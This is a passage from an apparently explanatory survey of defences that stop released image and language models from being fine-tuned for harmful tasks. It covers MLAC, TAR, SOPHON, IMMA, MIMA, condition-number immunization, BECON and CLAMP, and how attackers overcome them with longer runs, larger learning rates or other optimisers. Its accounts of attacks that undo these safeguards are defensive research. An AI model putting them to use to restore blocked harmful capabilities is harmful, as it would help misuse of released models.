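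In the MLAC test, the desired task was naming a person's profession and the harmful task was identifying their gender. Identifying gender stood in for more dangerous uses, such as a government searching texts for members of a persecuted minority.

A random model could learn the gender task from ten of the original biographies because of how De-Arteaga and colleagues made the labels. They inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns in the biography, since nobody had asked the subjects. The label therefore came from words the model could see, such as "she", and even a model that has not been trained on English can learn to use one frequent word from ten examples.

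Once Henderson and colleagues had neutralised the pronouns, the remaining clues were much weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues had similarly deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr", then trained two classifiers to guess gender from 42,000 of the stripped biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The classifiers were 65.5% and 68.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful words left included "husband", "mother" and "women". Pre-training probably helps with such clues. A pre-trained model has already learned which words occur in similar contexts, so an example containing "husband" can also teach it something about "mother", whereas a random model has to learn about each word separately.

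Even a gap of zero would not stop anyone from sorting ordinary biographies by gender, since they could just search for "she".

The two tasks also overlap, because profession helps predict gender. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, so a program that recognises surgeons and always guesses "man" will be right for about 85% of them. A model that can still name professions must therefore keep some information about gender. An attacker with 200 examples would see only about seven people per occupation on average, too few to learn the gender split of most occupations reliably. But the attacker could instead take the model's guess at the profession and look up the share of women in published employment statistics, without any fine-tuning. Blocking cannot prevent this without also damaging the desired task.

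### The attack and the result

Henderson and colleagues ran MLAC for 50,000 outer-loop steps on the training part of the collection. They then fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, using 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies from a part that MLAC had not used. For each amount of data, they ran 50 trials, varying settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and which layers to freeze.

The blocked model reached nearly the same accuracy as the random model at every amount of data, so the few-shot adaptation gap on gender identification was close to zero by the formula for data.

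Adversarial censoring had no visible effect on how well the model learned to identify gender. Like MLAC, it trained the body on professions and against an adversary, so neither of those can explain why MLAC did better. The main difference was that MLAC also simulated fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues compared runs with K set to 0, 4 and 16, and concluded that the length of the inner loop was vital. Sixteen steps were enough to bring the model close to random performance.

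It is surprising that sixteen steps were enough, because the actual attackers could take up to 1,000. The sine-wave experiment is a partial parallel, since the effect of meta-learning there also lasted beyond the number of steps used in training. The small amount of data probably matters too. A network can fit 20 or even 200 short texts almost perfectly long before step 1,000, and further training then teaches it little about new biographies. An attacker with thousands of examples could gain more from a long run, but the experiment did not cover that case.

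The developer, by contrast, had a lot of harmful data. To block gender identification, MLAC used the training part of a collection of almost 400,000 labelled biographies, while the attacker had at most 200. Labelled data is easy to get for gender because pronouns supply the labels. It would be much harder to get for a task whose examples are rare or dangerous to collect, which is also where an attacker is most likely to be short of data.

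### The profession task

The blocked model did better at naming professions than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples, and its results varied little. The comparison favoured MLAC because the desired-task loss had trained the blocked model on profession labels throughout the 50,000 steps, whereas the ordinary model learned the professions only from its few examples. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this made the result expected. They used separate biographies for the final tuning and scoring, so the blocked model had not simply memorised the answers.

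The result shows that a network can still do one task while MLAC blocks another, even when the two overlap. It does not show whether blocking lowers accuracy on the first task, or by how much. Measuring that would require comparing the blocked model with a BERT-tiny trained on the same number of profession labels without the harmful-task term. Blocking may well lower accuracy, since censoring did so on the main task in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*.

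The experiment checked only the profession task, which had been in the loss from the start. One of the questions Henderson and colleagues listed for future study was whether a blocked model can still be fine-tuned for other desired tasks.

### From four million weights to eight billion

BERT-tiny may also have been an easy case because it is so small. *Well-Read Students Learn Better* compared models of 24 sizes on judging whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. Pre-trained models made much better use of additional weights than models that started from random weights. If the same is true of harmful tasks, the gap grows with model size, and a method that closes it in the smallest model of a family would have to remove more in a larger one.

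*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, includes a trial of MLAC on a model about 2,000 times larger, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to block knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Llama predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 128,256, so the simulated attacker's loss no longer came from a choice between two labels. When the researchers reversed the sign of this loss without capping it, training became unstable at a variety of settings. The method produced a model they could test after they capped the loss at ln 128,256, or about 11.8, which is the loss of a model that assigns every token the same probability.

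The table shows its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The figures after attack are averages over 26 kinds of fine-tuning for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. The general exam covers a wide range of subjects but leaves out those closest to the blocked subject.

| Blocked subject | Hazardous questions: unblocked | MLAC before attack | MLAC after attack | General exam: unblocked | MLAC |
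|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 50.6 | 67.3 | 49.1 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 29.9 | 33.6 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 26.6 | 35.1 | 68.2 | 36.0 |

MLAC removed 44% of the unblocked model's lead over random guessing in biology, 62% in chemistry and 53% in cybersecurity. But scores on the general exam also fell by 18 to 32 points, and the model blocked on cybersecurity scored only 11 points above guessing on that exam. Part of the apparent protection may therefore be general damage, since a model that has lost much of its general knowledge will also do worse on hazardous questions.

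Researchers built this baseline to compare with their own method, so it may not be the best that MLAC can do at this scale. But they did find a weakness in reversing the attacker's loss. The loss became very high in the first few steps of simulated fine-tuning and then dropped back, so the attacker could simply continue. This resembles the false success in the sixteen-step example above, though here it appeared even with a cap. TAR uses a different loss for the outer loop, partly for this reason.

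The BERT-tiny test also used attackers very similar to the simulated one. They had more steps and could vary their settings, but still used ordinary fine-tuning on biographies from the same collection. Henderson and colleagues left to future work tests on other datasets and tests of methods that train small added modules instead of the whole network. Later work on other defences suggests that such differences matter. Rosati and colleagues found that the earlier defences they tested failed when they varied the learning rate. Li and colleagues, who trace this line of research back to task blocking, found that four later methods had adapted too closely to the attacker their developers simulated.

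## Can image classifiers and image generators be blocked in the same way?

Image classifiers and image generators can largely be blocked in the same way. The two-loop training behind MLAC works on image models too, and the main difference between the two cases is the loss. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used this training to stop classifiers from learning chosen kinds of object and to stop text-to-image generators from relearning a painter's style. The first results were strong, but later tests have revised them, and only one of the three main studies compared its blocked model with a random one.

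### Lowering performance without simulating fine-tuning

An earlier method, non-transferable learning, had a commercial purpose. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted a company to be able to release a model that works on authorised data and fails on other data. One of their examples was a recommendation system that works for adults but not for teenagers. Training keeps the loss on authorised data, L_S, low while raising the loss on restricted data, L_A:

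L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

L_dis measures how far apart the network's features are for the two kinds of data. α is a scaling factor, and β is a cap that stops the second term from outweighing the first. Without L_dis, training might change only the last layers and leave the features similar for both kinds of data. Wang and colleagues pointed out that anyone with a few labelled examples could then easily restore the lost performance.

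Separating the features did not prevent this either. Deng and colleagues used the method to make a classifier fail on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then fine-tuned it on the same data. Its accuracy rose from 10.3%, about the same as guessing, to 72.5% after five passes through the data and 84.4% after twenty. An unprotected model reached 84.8%. Like adversarial censoring, the method uses a loss that depends only on the model before fine-tuning.

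*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) lists eleven studies in this field, only three of which tested fine-tuning on the restricted data. Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning on authorised data, and their protection survived attacks that used up to 30% of it. A later attack broke the protection with less than 10%.

### Blocking chosen classes when images are few

Learning to Obstruct, the method of Zheng and colleagues, comes closest to the few-shot adaptation gap in its aim. It changes a pre-trained image network so that a few-shot learner will do badly on a restricted set of classes, R, and well on the other classes, R′. Leaving out the weights that the learner adds for itself, the objective is

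min_θ E[ L_R′(θ̃) − L_R(θ̃) ], where θ̃ = F(θ, D)

F is the simulated attacker, a few-shot learner that turns the released weights θ into θ̃ by training on a small set of images D. E is the average over many small tasks. The program measures both losses on images that the learner has not trained on.

Unlike MLAC's desired-task loss, L_R′ is the loss after fine-tuning, so the objective also protects the model's ability to learn the other classes.

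For the main test, Zheng and colleagues sorted 380 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into ten groups such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They used one group to tune the method and then blocked each of the other nine in turn. Blocking took 200 steps of 28 seconds each, or about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. In each step, the program ran the simulated learner for 20 gradient steps on each of 20 tasks and then updated the network.

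The experiments used two classic few-shot learners. ProtoNet averages the features of each class's labelled images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. MetaOptNet fits a linear classifier to the features. A separate test involved fine-tuning CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. The table gives the average DropRatio, which is the accuracy lost on restricted classes divided by the accuracy lost on the others. It also shows two simpler methods, one that only raises the loss on restricted classes and one that uses both losses but doesn't simulate a learner.

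| Learner | Labelled images per class | Raising the restricted loss only | Both losses, no simulated learner | Learning to Obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 1 | 1.10 | 3.77 | 4.42 |
| ProtoNet | 5 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| MetaOptNet | 1 | 1.95 | 8.65 | 8.85 |
| MetaOptNet | 5 | 1.94 | 10.11 | 13.40 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 5 | 2.80 | 2.32 | 7.65 |

These ratios may make the drops in accuracy seem larger than they are. The other classes lost only about 2 points, so the restricted classes lost roughly 9 points with ProtoNet and one image per class, 5 points with ProtoNet and five images per class, and about 15 points with CLIP. The paper illustrates the method with a larger drop, from 92% to 66% on devices such as clocks and guitars, with a loss of at most 3 points on birds and dogs, but devices were the group used for tuning.

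Simulating the learner made little difference with ProtoNet, or with MetaOptNet when there was one image per class, probably because those tests involved none of the harmful fine-tuning that the simulation prepares for. The learner updated the network only on tasks made from unrestricted classes, and used the restricted images afterwards to compute the averages or fit the linear classifier. In the CLIP test, the learner did update the network on five images of every class, including the restricted ones, and simulation more than tripled the ratio.

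The CLIP test also comes closest to the attack in the gap's definition. For one blocked group, mammals, the ratio was 9.93 when the attacker had five images per class. It fell to 2.82 with four times as many images, and to 3.64 with the original images and four times as much training. Zheng and colleagues stress that the attacker recovered only part of the lost accuracy. But if the other classes lose 2 points, a fall from 9.93 to 2.82 shrinks the damage to the restricted classes from about 20 points to 6.

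Some classes are hard to block separately. In a test on photographs of celebrities, blocking recognition of blond hair also made brown hair harder to recognise.

Zheng and colleagues did not test a network with random weights, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap they closed. It was probably a small part, because such a network would do little better than guessing after seeing five images per class, whereas the blocked networks typically lost between 5 and 15 points from a much higher starting level.

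### Why raising the ordinary loss is unstable

Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON for both classifiers and generators. Its training alternates between two stages. The first simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on the restricted task, adds up a loss over all the resulting models, and changes the released weights to make those models worse at the task. The second trains the model normally on its original task. The simulated attackers use different learning rates and different numbers of images per step, and some replace the model's last layer before fine-tuning.

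Deng and colleagues first tried to raise the ordinary cross-entropy loss of the fine-tuned models. In some runs the loss jumped about wildly, and in others the program returned invalid numbers. The gradient explains why. If ŷ_i is the probability that the model gives to class i, and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw output for that class is

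ŷ_i − y_i

In normal training, this difference shrinks as the predictions improve, so the steps get smaller and the weights settle. When the goal is to raise the loss, the difference grows as the predictions get worse, and because the loss has no maximum, the weights have no point at which to settle. Researchers who later tried MLAC on Llama had the same problem until they capped the loss.

Deng and colleagues avoided this by choosing losses that the program can minimise. Their inverse cross-entropy is −log(1 − ŷ_c), where ŷ_c is the probability the model gives the correct class. It reaches its minimum, and its gradient vanishes, when that probability is zero. Another loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform. With C classes, its gradient is ŷ_i − 1/C, which vanishes when all classes have the same probability.

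The choice of loss affects what gets blocked. Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled examples and targets one task, so it could block recognition of race from photographs of faces while still allowing other uses of those photographs. The uniform loss needs only the images and suppresses every kind of classification on them.

Neither loss suits a generator, because a generator doesn't choose between labels. The generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture is left. During training, the program adds noise ε to a real picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture x_t and the step number t. The usual loss is the squared error ‖ε − f(x_t, t)‖². Raising it is unstable for the same reason as before, so SOPHON minimises

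‖f(x_t, t)‖²

on the restricted pictures. This trains the network to predict no noise in them, and a network that predicts no noise removes none. The rest of the method is the same as for a classifier.

### Below the random baseline, then above it

SOPHON is the only one of the three methods whose developers trained a randomly initialized model for comparison. They used a classifier with 54 million weights, pre-trained on about 13,000 photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes, and blocked it from learning five other image collections, one at a time. The attacker had thousands or tens of thousands of labelled images, so this was not a few-shot test. The table shows accuracy after twenty passes of fine-tuning.

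| Restricted task | Random | Unblocked | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC (the same classes, more images) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL (similar classes, few images) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

The blocked model did far worse than the random one on every task, while its accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6% to between 96% and 98%. On these figures the gap is heavily negative. MNIST is a weak test of the gap, though, because pre-training gave the unblocked model an advantage of only 0.6 points.

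Fine-tuning the blocked model seems to have stalled. On SVHN, accuracy stayed at 19.6% from the first pass to the last, matching the share of test images that show the digit 1. On MNIST, it stayed at 11.3% for most of the attack, again matching the share of 1s. The model was almost certainly labeling every picture "1". A network can be stuck like this and still have useful features in its earlier layers.

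Some other scores were so low that they could help an attacker. In CIFAR-10 attacks at the lowest learning rates, the blocked model was right about 1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. MLAC's calibration step prevents this kind of leak, but SOPHON has no equivalent. Inverse cross-entropy even encourages it by rewarding the model for giving the correct class the lowest probability, so an attacker might recover the answer by picking the class that the model ranks last.

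Longer attacks can overcome the block. Deng and colleagues tried five optimisers on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was still rising after twenty passes with three of them, so they continued those runs for thirty more. Two of the three ended at 75.6% and 78.8%, 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch. The third averaged 49.8% over five repeats with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some of its runs had probably overcome the block while others had not.

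The attacker's best result over all five optimisers was about 90% for the unblocked model, 65% for the randomly initialised one and 79% for the blocked one. Blocking therefore removed a little under half of the unblocked model's 25-point advantage over the random one. It was more effective at slowing the attacker, since the successful attacks took 40 to 50 passes and training from scratch took three or four. An attacker with little computing time would have done better to train from scratch, but one who could run the longer attack still gained from the released weights.

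For the generator, Deng and colleagues pre-trained a diffusion model on small photographs of everyday things and blocked it from learning to generate faces. A model that predicts no noise has a loss of about 1. The blocked model's loss fell from 0.990 to 0.705 after twenty passes, compared with 0.479 for a model that started from random weights. The unblocked model reached 0.457 after one pass. The blocked model's loss showed no sign of levelling off, having fallen from 0.750 to 0.705 over the last five passes, but Deng and colleagues ran the thirty extra passes only for the classifier.

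Hong and colleagues later tested SOPHON and four other methods against 15 attacks and judged that existing methods were not robust enough.

### Keeping an erased concept erased

*IMMA* concerns models relearning removed concepts. A developer can fine-tune a text-to-image model so that a prompt such as "a parachute" no longer produces a parachute, but an attacker can quickly undo this with a few pictures. In the main test, the attack made three passes over twenty pictures using LoRA, which trains small added modules and leaves the original weights unchanged.

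Like the other methods, IMMA trains against a simulated attacker:

max_θ L(x_I ; θ, φ*), where φ* = argmin_φ L(x_A ; θ, φ)

φ stands for the weights that the attacker trains, which may be new modules or part of the model itself. The attacker chooses them to lower the loss on one batch of pictures of the concept, x_A. The outer loop then changes the released weights θ to raise the loss on another batch, x_I. It changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt with the picture.

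Running the inner attack to completion would take too long, so the program approximates it with a single gradient step. Because one step makes a weak attacker, the program lets the attacker continue from its previous weights in each round instead of restarting it. The program also copies any changes the attacker has made to the model's own weights into the model before the outer step. When the researchers left out either measure, the attacker could learn the concept again. With both, blocking one concept took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

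In the classifier test described earlier, the object appeared in 2.2% of the blocked models' images after this attack, up from 1.3% before it. Without blocking, it appeared in 45.5% after the attack. The study has no random baseline, but a random generator fine-tuned on twenty pictures would produce noise, in which a classifier would hardly ever find a parachute. Its score would be close to zero, and the blocked models came within about two points of that. This is the nearest any of the three methods came to closing the gap, although only for one short attack of the kind the developers had simulated. Retests in 2026 revised the result.

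Some of the effect may also come from general damage to the model. The objective has no term for preserving other concepts, and for nine other objects, the share of images in which the classifier recognised the object fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. When the blocked object was a garbage truck, the share fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation.

Protection was weaker in other tests. When an attacker tried to restore nudity to a model from which it had been erased, the model produced about 40% as many nudity detections as the original, and blocking cut this to about 20%. The study also tested personalisation, which teaches a generator to depict a particular object from four to six photographs. Against DreamBooth, a personalisation method that fine-tunes the network itself, the similarity gap ratio averaged only 2.3% on CLIP similarity and 12% on DINO. The ratio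 was negative for a chair and a lighthouse, but in those cases DreamBooth had also failed on the unblocked model.

A developer will usually want to block more than one concept, but repeating IMMA for each concept harms the rest of the model more each time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) therefore introduces MIMA, a version of IMMA that blocks several concepts at once. In each round, MIMA makes one copy of the model per concept and fine-tunes each copy for a single step. It then merges the copies into one model and changes the released weights so that the merged model has a high loss on all the concepts.

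Merging averages most of the weights. In the part of the cross-attention layers that processes the prompt, the merged weights must instead match each fine-tuned copy on that copy's own concept, while staying as close as possible to the original model on a set of ordinary prompts. This small optimisation problem has an exact formula for its solution, so the outer loop can calculate how a change in the released weights would affect the merged weights.

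Zheng and Yeh tested MIMA on three sets of three erased objects. Without blocking, LoRA brought the objects back in 39.0% of images on average. With MIMA, they appeared in 1.4%, slightly below the 1.9% for the erased model before the attack. With a simpler extension of IMMA, which trained on all three concepts together, they appeared in 15.6%. MIMA lowered the score on other objects from 81.7% to 77.1%. This was a much smaller loss than IMMA's, but the two studies used different methods to erase the concepts. The MIMA tests had no random baseline either, and each figure comes from a single run. The 2026 retests also covered MIMA.

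## Can harmful learning be slowed by reshaping the loss surface?

Reshaping the loss surface can slow harmful learning, and has stopped it in some tests. But a 2026 theorem shows that for a broad class of these defences, an attacker who understands the defence can regain the lost speed by training a larger model.

Most of the methods described so far train against a simulated attacker, so the developer has to guess how the real one will behave. Reshaping methods change properties of the loss surface that affect gradient descent in general, mainly its steepness and curvature, and some do this without simulating an attack.

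### Curvature and the condition number

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. For a model with a single weight w and the loss L = ½σw², the slope is σw and the curvature is σ. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ησ, where η is the learning rate. If η is below 2/σ, w shrinks towards zero, where the loss is lowest. If η is above 2/σ, each step overshoots zero by more than the last, and training diverges. A sharply curved surface therefore requires a low learning rate.

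With more than one weight, the curvature can differ between directions. The loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

is a long, narrow valley, steep across and almost flat along its floor. The steep direction keeps the learning rate below 0.002. At a rate of 0.001, a single step takes x all the way to zero, but y loses only a thousandth of its value.

For a model with many weights, the Hessian matrix H holds all the second derivatives of the loss. Its singular values, σ_max down to σ_min, give the amount of curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The condition number is the ratio of the extremes:

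κ = σ_max / σ_min

The valley above has κ = 1000, while a perfectly round bowl has κ = 1. A textbook result links this number to the speed of learning. If w* is the lowest point and w_t the weights after t steps at a well-chosen fixed learning rate, then

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w_0 − w*‖²

At κ = 10, the right-hand side shrinks by a tenth at each step and falls to 1% of its starting value after about 44 steps. At κ = 1,000, it takes about 4,600 steps. For large κ, the number of steps is roughly 4.6κ, so it doubles when the condition number doubles. The result holds only for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction and so have a single lowest point. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex, although the loss of a single linear layer on top of a frozen network can be.

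### Immunization by condition number

That simple case is linear probing, and it is where *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* starts. For the theory, the network is itself linear, so a square matrix θ turns each input into features. With a squared-error loss, and leaving out a constant factor, the Hessian for the attacker's layer is

H(θ) = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

X is a table with one row for each harmful example. The developer controls θ, so they can choose a θ that gives H a high condition number on the harmful data and a low condition number on the data for the desired task.

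The labels do not appear in the formula, so a developer who wants to block a task needs only its inputs, which is convenient when labels are expensive. However, in this setting the method cannot separate two tasks that use the same inputs. In the biography experiment, naming a profession and guessing a gender would have had the same K and so the same condition number. The more the two sets of data resemble each other, the less the method can separate the tasks. If their main directions of variation coincide in the same order, no θ can raise κ for one and lower it for the other.

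Training minimises the ordinary loss on the desired task plus two penalties. For a matrix with k non-zero singular values σ_i, the penalty on the harmful task is

R_ill = 1 / [ (1/2k) Σσ_i² − ½σ_min² ]

The bracket is half the difference between the average squared singular value and the smallest one. Minimising the penalty increases that difference, which pushes the smallest curvature well below the average. The penalty on the desired task, taken from earlier work, is half the difference between the largest squared singular value and the average, so minimising it evens out the curvature instead. The paper proves that a small enough step on either penalty alone always moves κ in the right direction, but notes that this guarantee may not hold when training combines both penalties with the loss.

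One test used a linear model of house prices, with sale price as the harmful target and lot size as the desired one. Another set of tests used all 90 ordered pairs of tasks in which each task was to recognise one handwritten digit. Further tests went beyond the theory to two deep image networks pre-trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). Their harmful tasks were recognising car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows the factor by which κ changed, relative to a layer trained on the raw input for the linear models and to the same network before immunization for the deep networks.

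| Test | κ on the harmful task | κ on the desired task |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, linear | × 18.9 | × 0.05 |
| Digits, linear | × 6.3 | × 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 |
| ResNet-18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 |
| ViT, car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 |

The harmful penalty alone did not work. On house prices, it multiplied κ by 90 for the harmful task, but also by 72 for the desired one.

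For the deep networks, multiplying κ by 2.4 would make the attacker take 2.4 times as many steps if the bound were exact, which is little extra computation when the attacker is training a single layer. ResNet-18 also lost about six points of ImageNet accuracy when the researchers blocked car models, although the ViT gained one.

A high condition number also protects only against attackers who are short of computing time. An invertible linear θ destroys no information, so the best layer on top of it performs as well as before, and the attacker merely takes longer to find it. With squared error, the attacker can compute that layer from a textbook formula, without gradient descent. Under the 2023 formulas, the method can reduce the compute an attacker saves without changing the few-shot adaptation gap. Later in 2026, Li and colleagues found that even the slowdown shrank against attackers who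 trained differently.

### Why a slowly falling bound does not prove slow learning

The theory also has a gap, because the inequality only sets an upper bound on the distance to the lowest point. The distance can fall quickly even if the bound falls slowly, so learning may still be fast. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* and add that the attacker may lose very little time if the harmful loss is steep near the released weights.

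The narrow valley shows both points. From x = 1, y = 1, one step at a learning rate of 0.001 cuts the loss from 500.5 to about 0.5, a 99.9% reduction despite a condition number of 1,000. The weights have covered only part of the distance to the minimum, since y is still 0.999, but an attacker wants a low loss and has no reason to care about the remaining distance.

To show that learning is slow, one needs a floor under the remaining loss. Nguyen and colleagues derive one for strongly convex losses. Writing G_t for the loss that remains above the minimum after t steps, it has the form

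G_t ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(pt) G_0 − (a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the way)

The power p is 1 at very low learning rates and 3 at higher ones, and the weights in the sum grow with the learning rate. A high condition number κ keeps the first term from shrinking. But if the gradients are large, the second term cancels the first, and the floor drops to zero or below and no longer provides a guarantee. The developer therefore needs both a high κ and small gradients on the harmful task.

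Small gradients might seem to suggest that the model has almost learned the task already, since gradients also vanish at the lowest point. Another inequality in the paper shows when this is so:

G ≤ ‖∇L‖² / (2σ_min)

If the gradient has length 0.1, the loss can be at most 0.005 above its minimum when σ_min = 1, but as much as 5 above it when σ_min = 0.001. A model can therefore have a small gradient and a loss far above the minimum only if the surface has very little curvature in some direction.

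### How long a plateau delays an attacker

A region where the loss is high and nearly flat is a plateau. A model with two weights that multiplies them together and should arrive at 1 has the loss

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂)²

At (1, 0) the loss is 0.5 and the slope is steep. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to (1, 0.5) and cuts the loss to 0.125. At (0.01, 0.01) the loss is also 0.5, but the gradient is only about 1/70 as large. After seven steps at the same learning rate, the loss is still 0.47. It then falls quickly, to 0.26 after ten steps and 0.0005 after thirteen.

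Learning is slower at the second point, even though a condition number of almost exactly 1 there, against about 2.6 at the first, would suggest the opposite. The loss is not convex at either point, so neither of the bounds above applies, and the same is true of real networks.

The example also shows that flattening the surface adds little delay. Near (0, 0), each step makes both weights about 1.5 times larger, so the gradient also grows by half and the attacker speeds up. Starting ten times closer to the centre, at (0.001, 0.001), makes the surface ten times flatter but delays the attacker by only about six more steps. To add a hundred steps, the developer would have to make the surface flatter by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. Plateaus in a real network may be harder to leave, but a small gradient is not enough on its own to cause a long delay.

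### BECON

The method that Nguyen and colleagues built on their analysis is called BECON. Its main term creates a plateau. At each training step, the program computes the gradient of the harmful loss and moves a copy of the weights by a fixed small distance ρ in the direction that lowers that loss fastest. For small ρ, the loss falls by about

ρ ‖∇L_H‖

BECON trains the released weights so that a trial round of harmful training lowers the loss on the harmful task as little as possible, which amounts to shrinking the gradient of that loss. It gives the most weight to the examples whose loss changes most in the trial, because an attacker would learn from those first.

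Two more terms raise the condition number. Nobody can compute the Hessian of a large language model directly, because for 7 billion weights it would have about 49 billion billion entries, so BECON uses a known approximation built from gradients. It splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes the average gradient of each. The squared length of the longest average gradient, times a constant, is a lower limit on the largest singular value of the approximate Hessian. The squared length of the shortest gives an upper limit on the smallest non-zero singular value. Training lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest, which requires two extra gradient computations per step.

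The condition-number terms partly conflict with the plateau term, since one of them lengthens a harmful gradient while the plateau term shortens harmful gradients. An experiment that added the two kinds of term separately suggests that the plateau term accounts for most of the protection. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, safety training and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, most of them school mathematics but a fifth of them harmful. They measured the share of its answers to malicious questions that a moderation model flagged as harmful. With ordinary safety training, the share was 23.9%. Adding only the condition-number terms reduced it to 20.1%, and adding only the plateau term reduced it to 10.4%. With everything together it was 3.7%, so the condition-number terms helped once the plateau was in place.

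In that experiment, a company runs the fine-tuning for its customers and controls the settings. But someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model for as long as they like, on harmful data alone. The next table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that are harmful under that attack. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, and RepNoise tries to turn the network's harmful features into noise.

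| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON gives excellent protection for ten passes but very little after fifty, and RepNoise does better in between. Raising the learning rate fivefold had a similar effect to adding passes, increasing the harmful share after BECON from 1.0% to 34.3%. This is roughly how a plateau should behave, with a long period of little learning followed by fast learning. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

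A third experiment is closer to the few-shot adaptation gap, because the attacker had very few examples. The researchers used an existing unlearning method to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in the language model Zephyr-7B, until it answered about 26% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Fine-tuning on 60 samples then raised its accuracy to 63%. When they added BECON's terms to the unlearning, the same attack reached only 36%. If a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, starting from Zephyr's weights gave the attacker an advantage of 38 points without BECON and 11 with it, a reduction of about 70%. The paper doesn't report how this reduction would change over the long fine-tuning runs that defeated BECON in the previous test. Such runs would take little compute with 60 samples.

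### Making each step smaller than the last

On the toy plateau, the attacker escapes because each step is longer than the one before. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, June 2026) presents CLAMP, a method that aims to make each step shorter than the one before. Like MLAC, CLAMP simulates a short attack, but it also tries to limit the total gain the attacker could make after the simulation ends.

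The idea comes from the study of dynamical systems. Suppose that each update is at most c times as long as the previous one, with c below 1. If the next update has length u, all the remaining updates together can move the weights by no more than

u + cu + c²u + … = u / (1 − c)

With u = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this is 0.1, even if the attacker trains forever. Training with this property is called contractive. If the weights can travel only a limited distance B, and the gradient and curvature in that region are known, the loss can fall by at most

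‖g‖B + ½ℓB²

Here g is the gradient at the end of the simulated attack, and ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature nearby. CLAMP adds this amount to the fall in loss during the simulation and trains the released weights to keep the total small. It estimates c without a Hessian by nudging the weights slightly and checking how much the nudge grows or shrinks after one update. Another term raises the curvature along the attacker's direction of movement, which makes long steps ineffective.

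Contraction alone would not protect a model, because the updates also shrink when training succeeds and the weights settle where the loss is low. The harmful loss has to be high where they settle, so CLAMP includes a term that keeps it high at the start, and the limit on its total fall is meant to keep it high to the end. The limit also depends on the attacker, because for gradient descent the learning rate and the curvature together determine the factor c. An attacker with a different learning rate or optimiser has a different c, which is not guaranteed to be below 1. The estimates of c and ℓ hold only near the path that the simulation followed.

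Sarker and colleagues compared CLAMP with condition-number immunization on recognising 196 car models, and measured protection with the similarity gap ratio. After ten passes of fine-tuning, the ratio was 29% for CLAMP and 8% for the older method. After fifty, CLAMP's ratio was still 24%, while the older method's had fallen below 2%. On an image generator, CLAMP's ratio rose slightly with longer training, from 25% to 29%. On the language model Mistral 7B, CLAMP did slightly better than the best earlier defence, with the attack failing 31.8% of the time compared with 29.5%.

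The protection was durable but not large. With 196 classes, guessing is right about 0.5% of the time. If a random network would score near that level, a ratio of 24% means roughly three quarters of the gap remained. CLAMP's protection also weakened in Li and colleagues' retests.

*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* (2025), like CLAMP, argues that the effect of a high condition number may not last. It proposes a trap, a low point in the harmful loss where training settles while the model still performs the task badly. Rosati and colleagues doubt that such traps make a sound defence. In their reading of the theory, bad low points are rare in deep networks, finding them is computationally intractable, and training methods that add random noise can escape them. They are also sceptical of flat surfaces, because these let the attacker use a higher learning rate without diverging.

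### Spectral deformation

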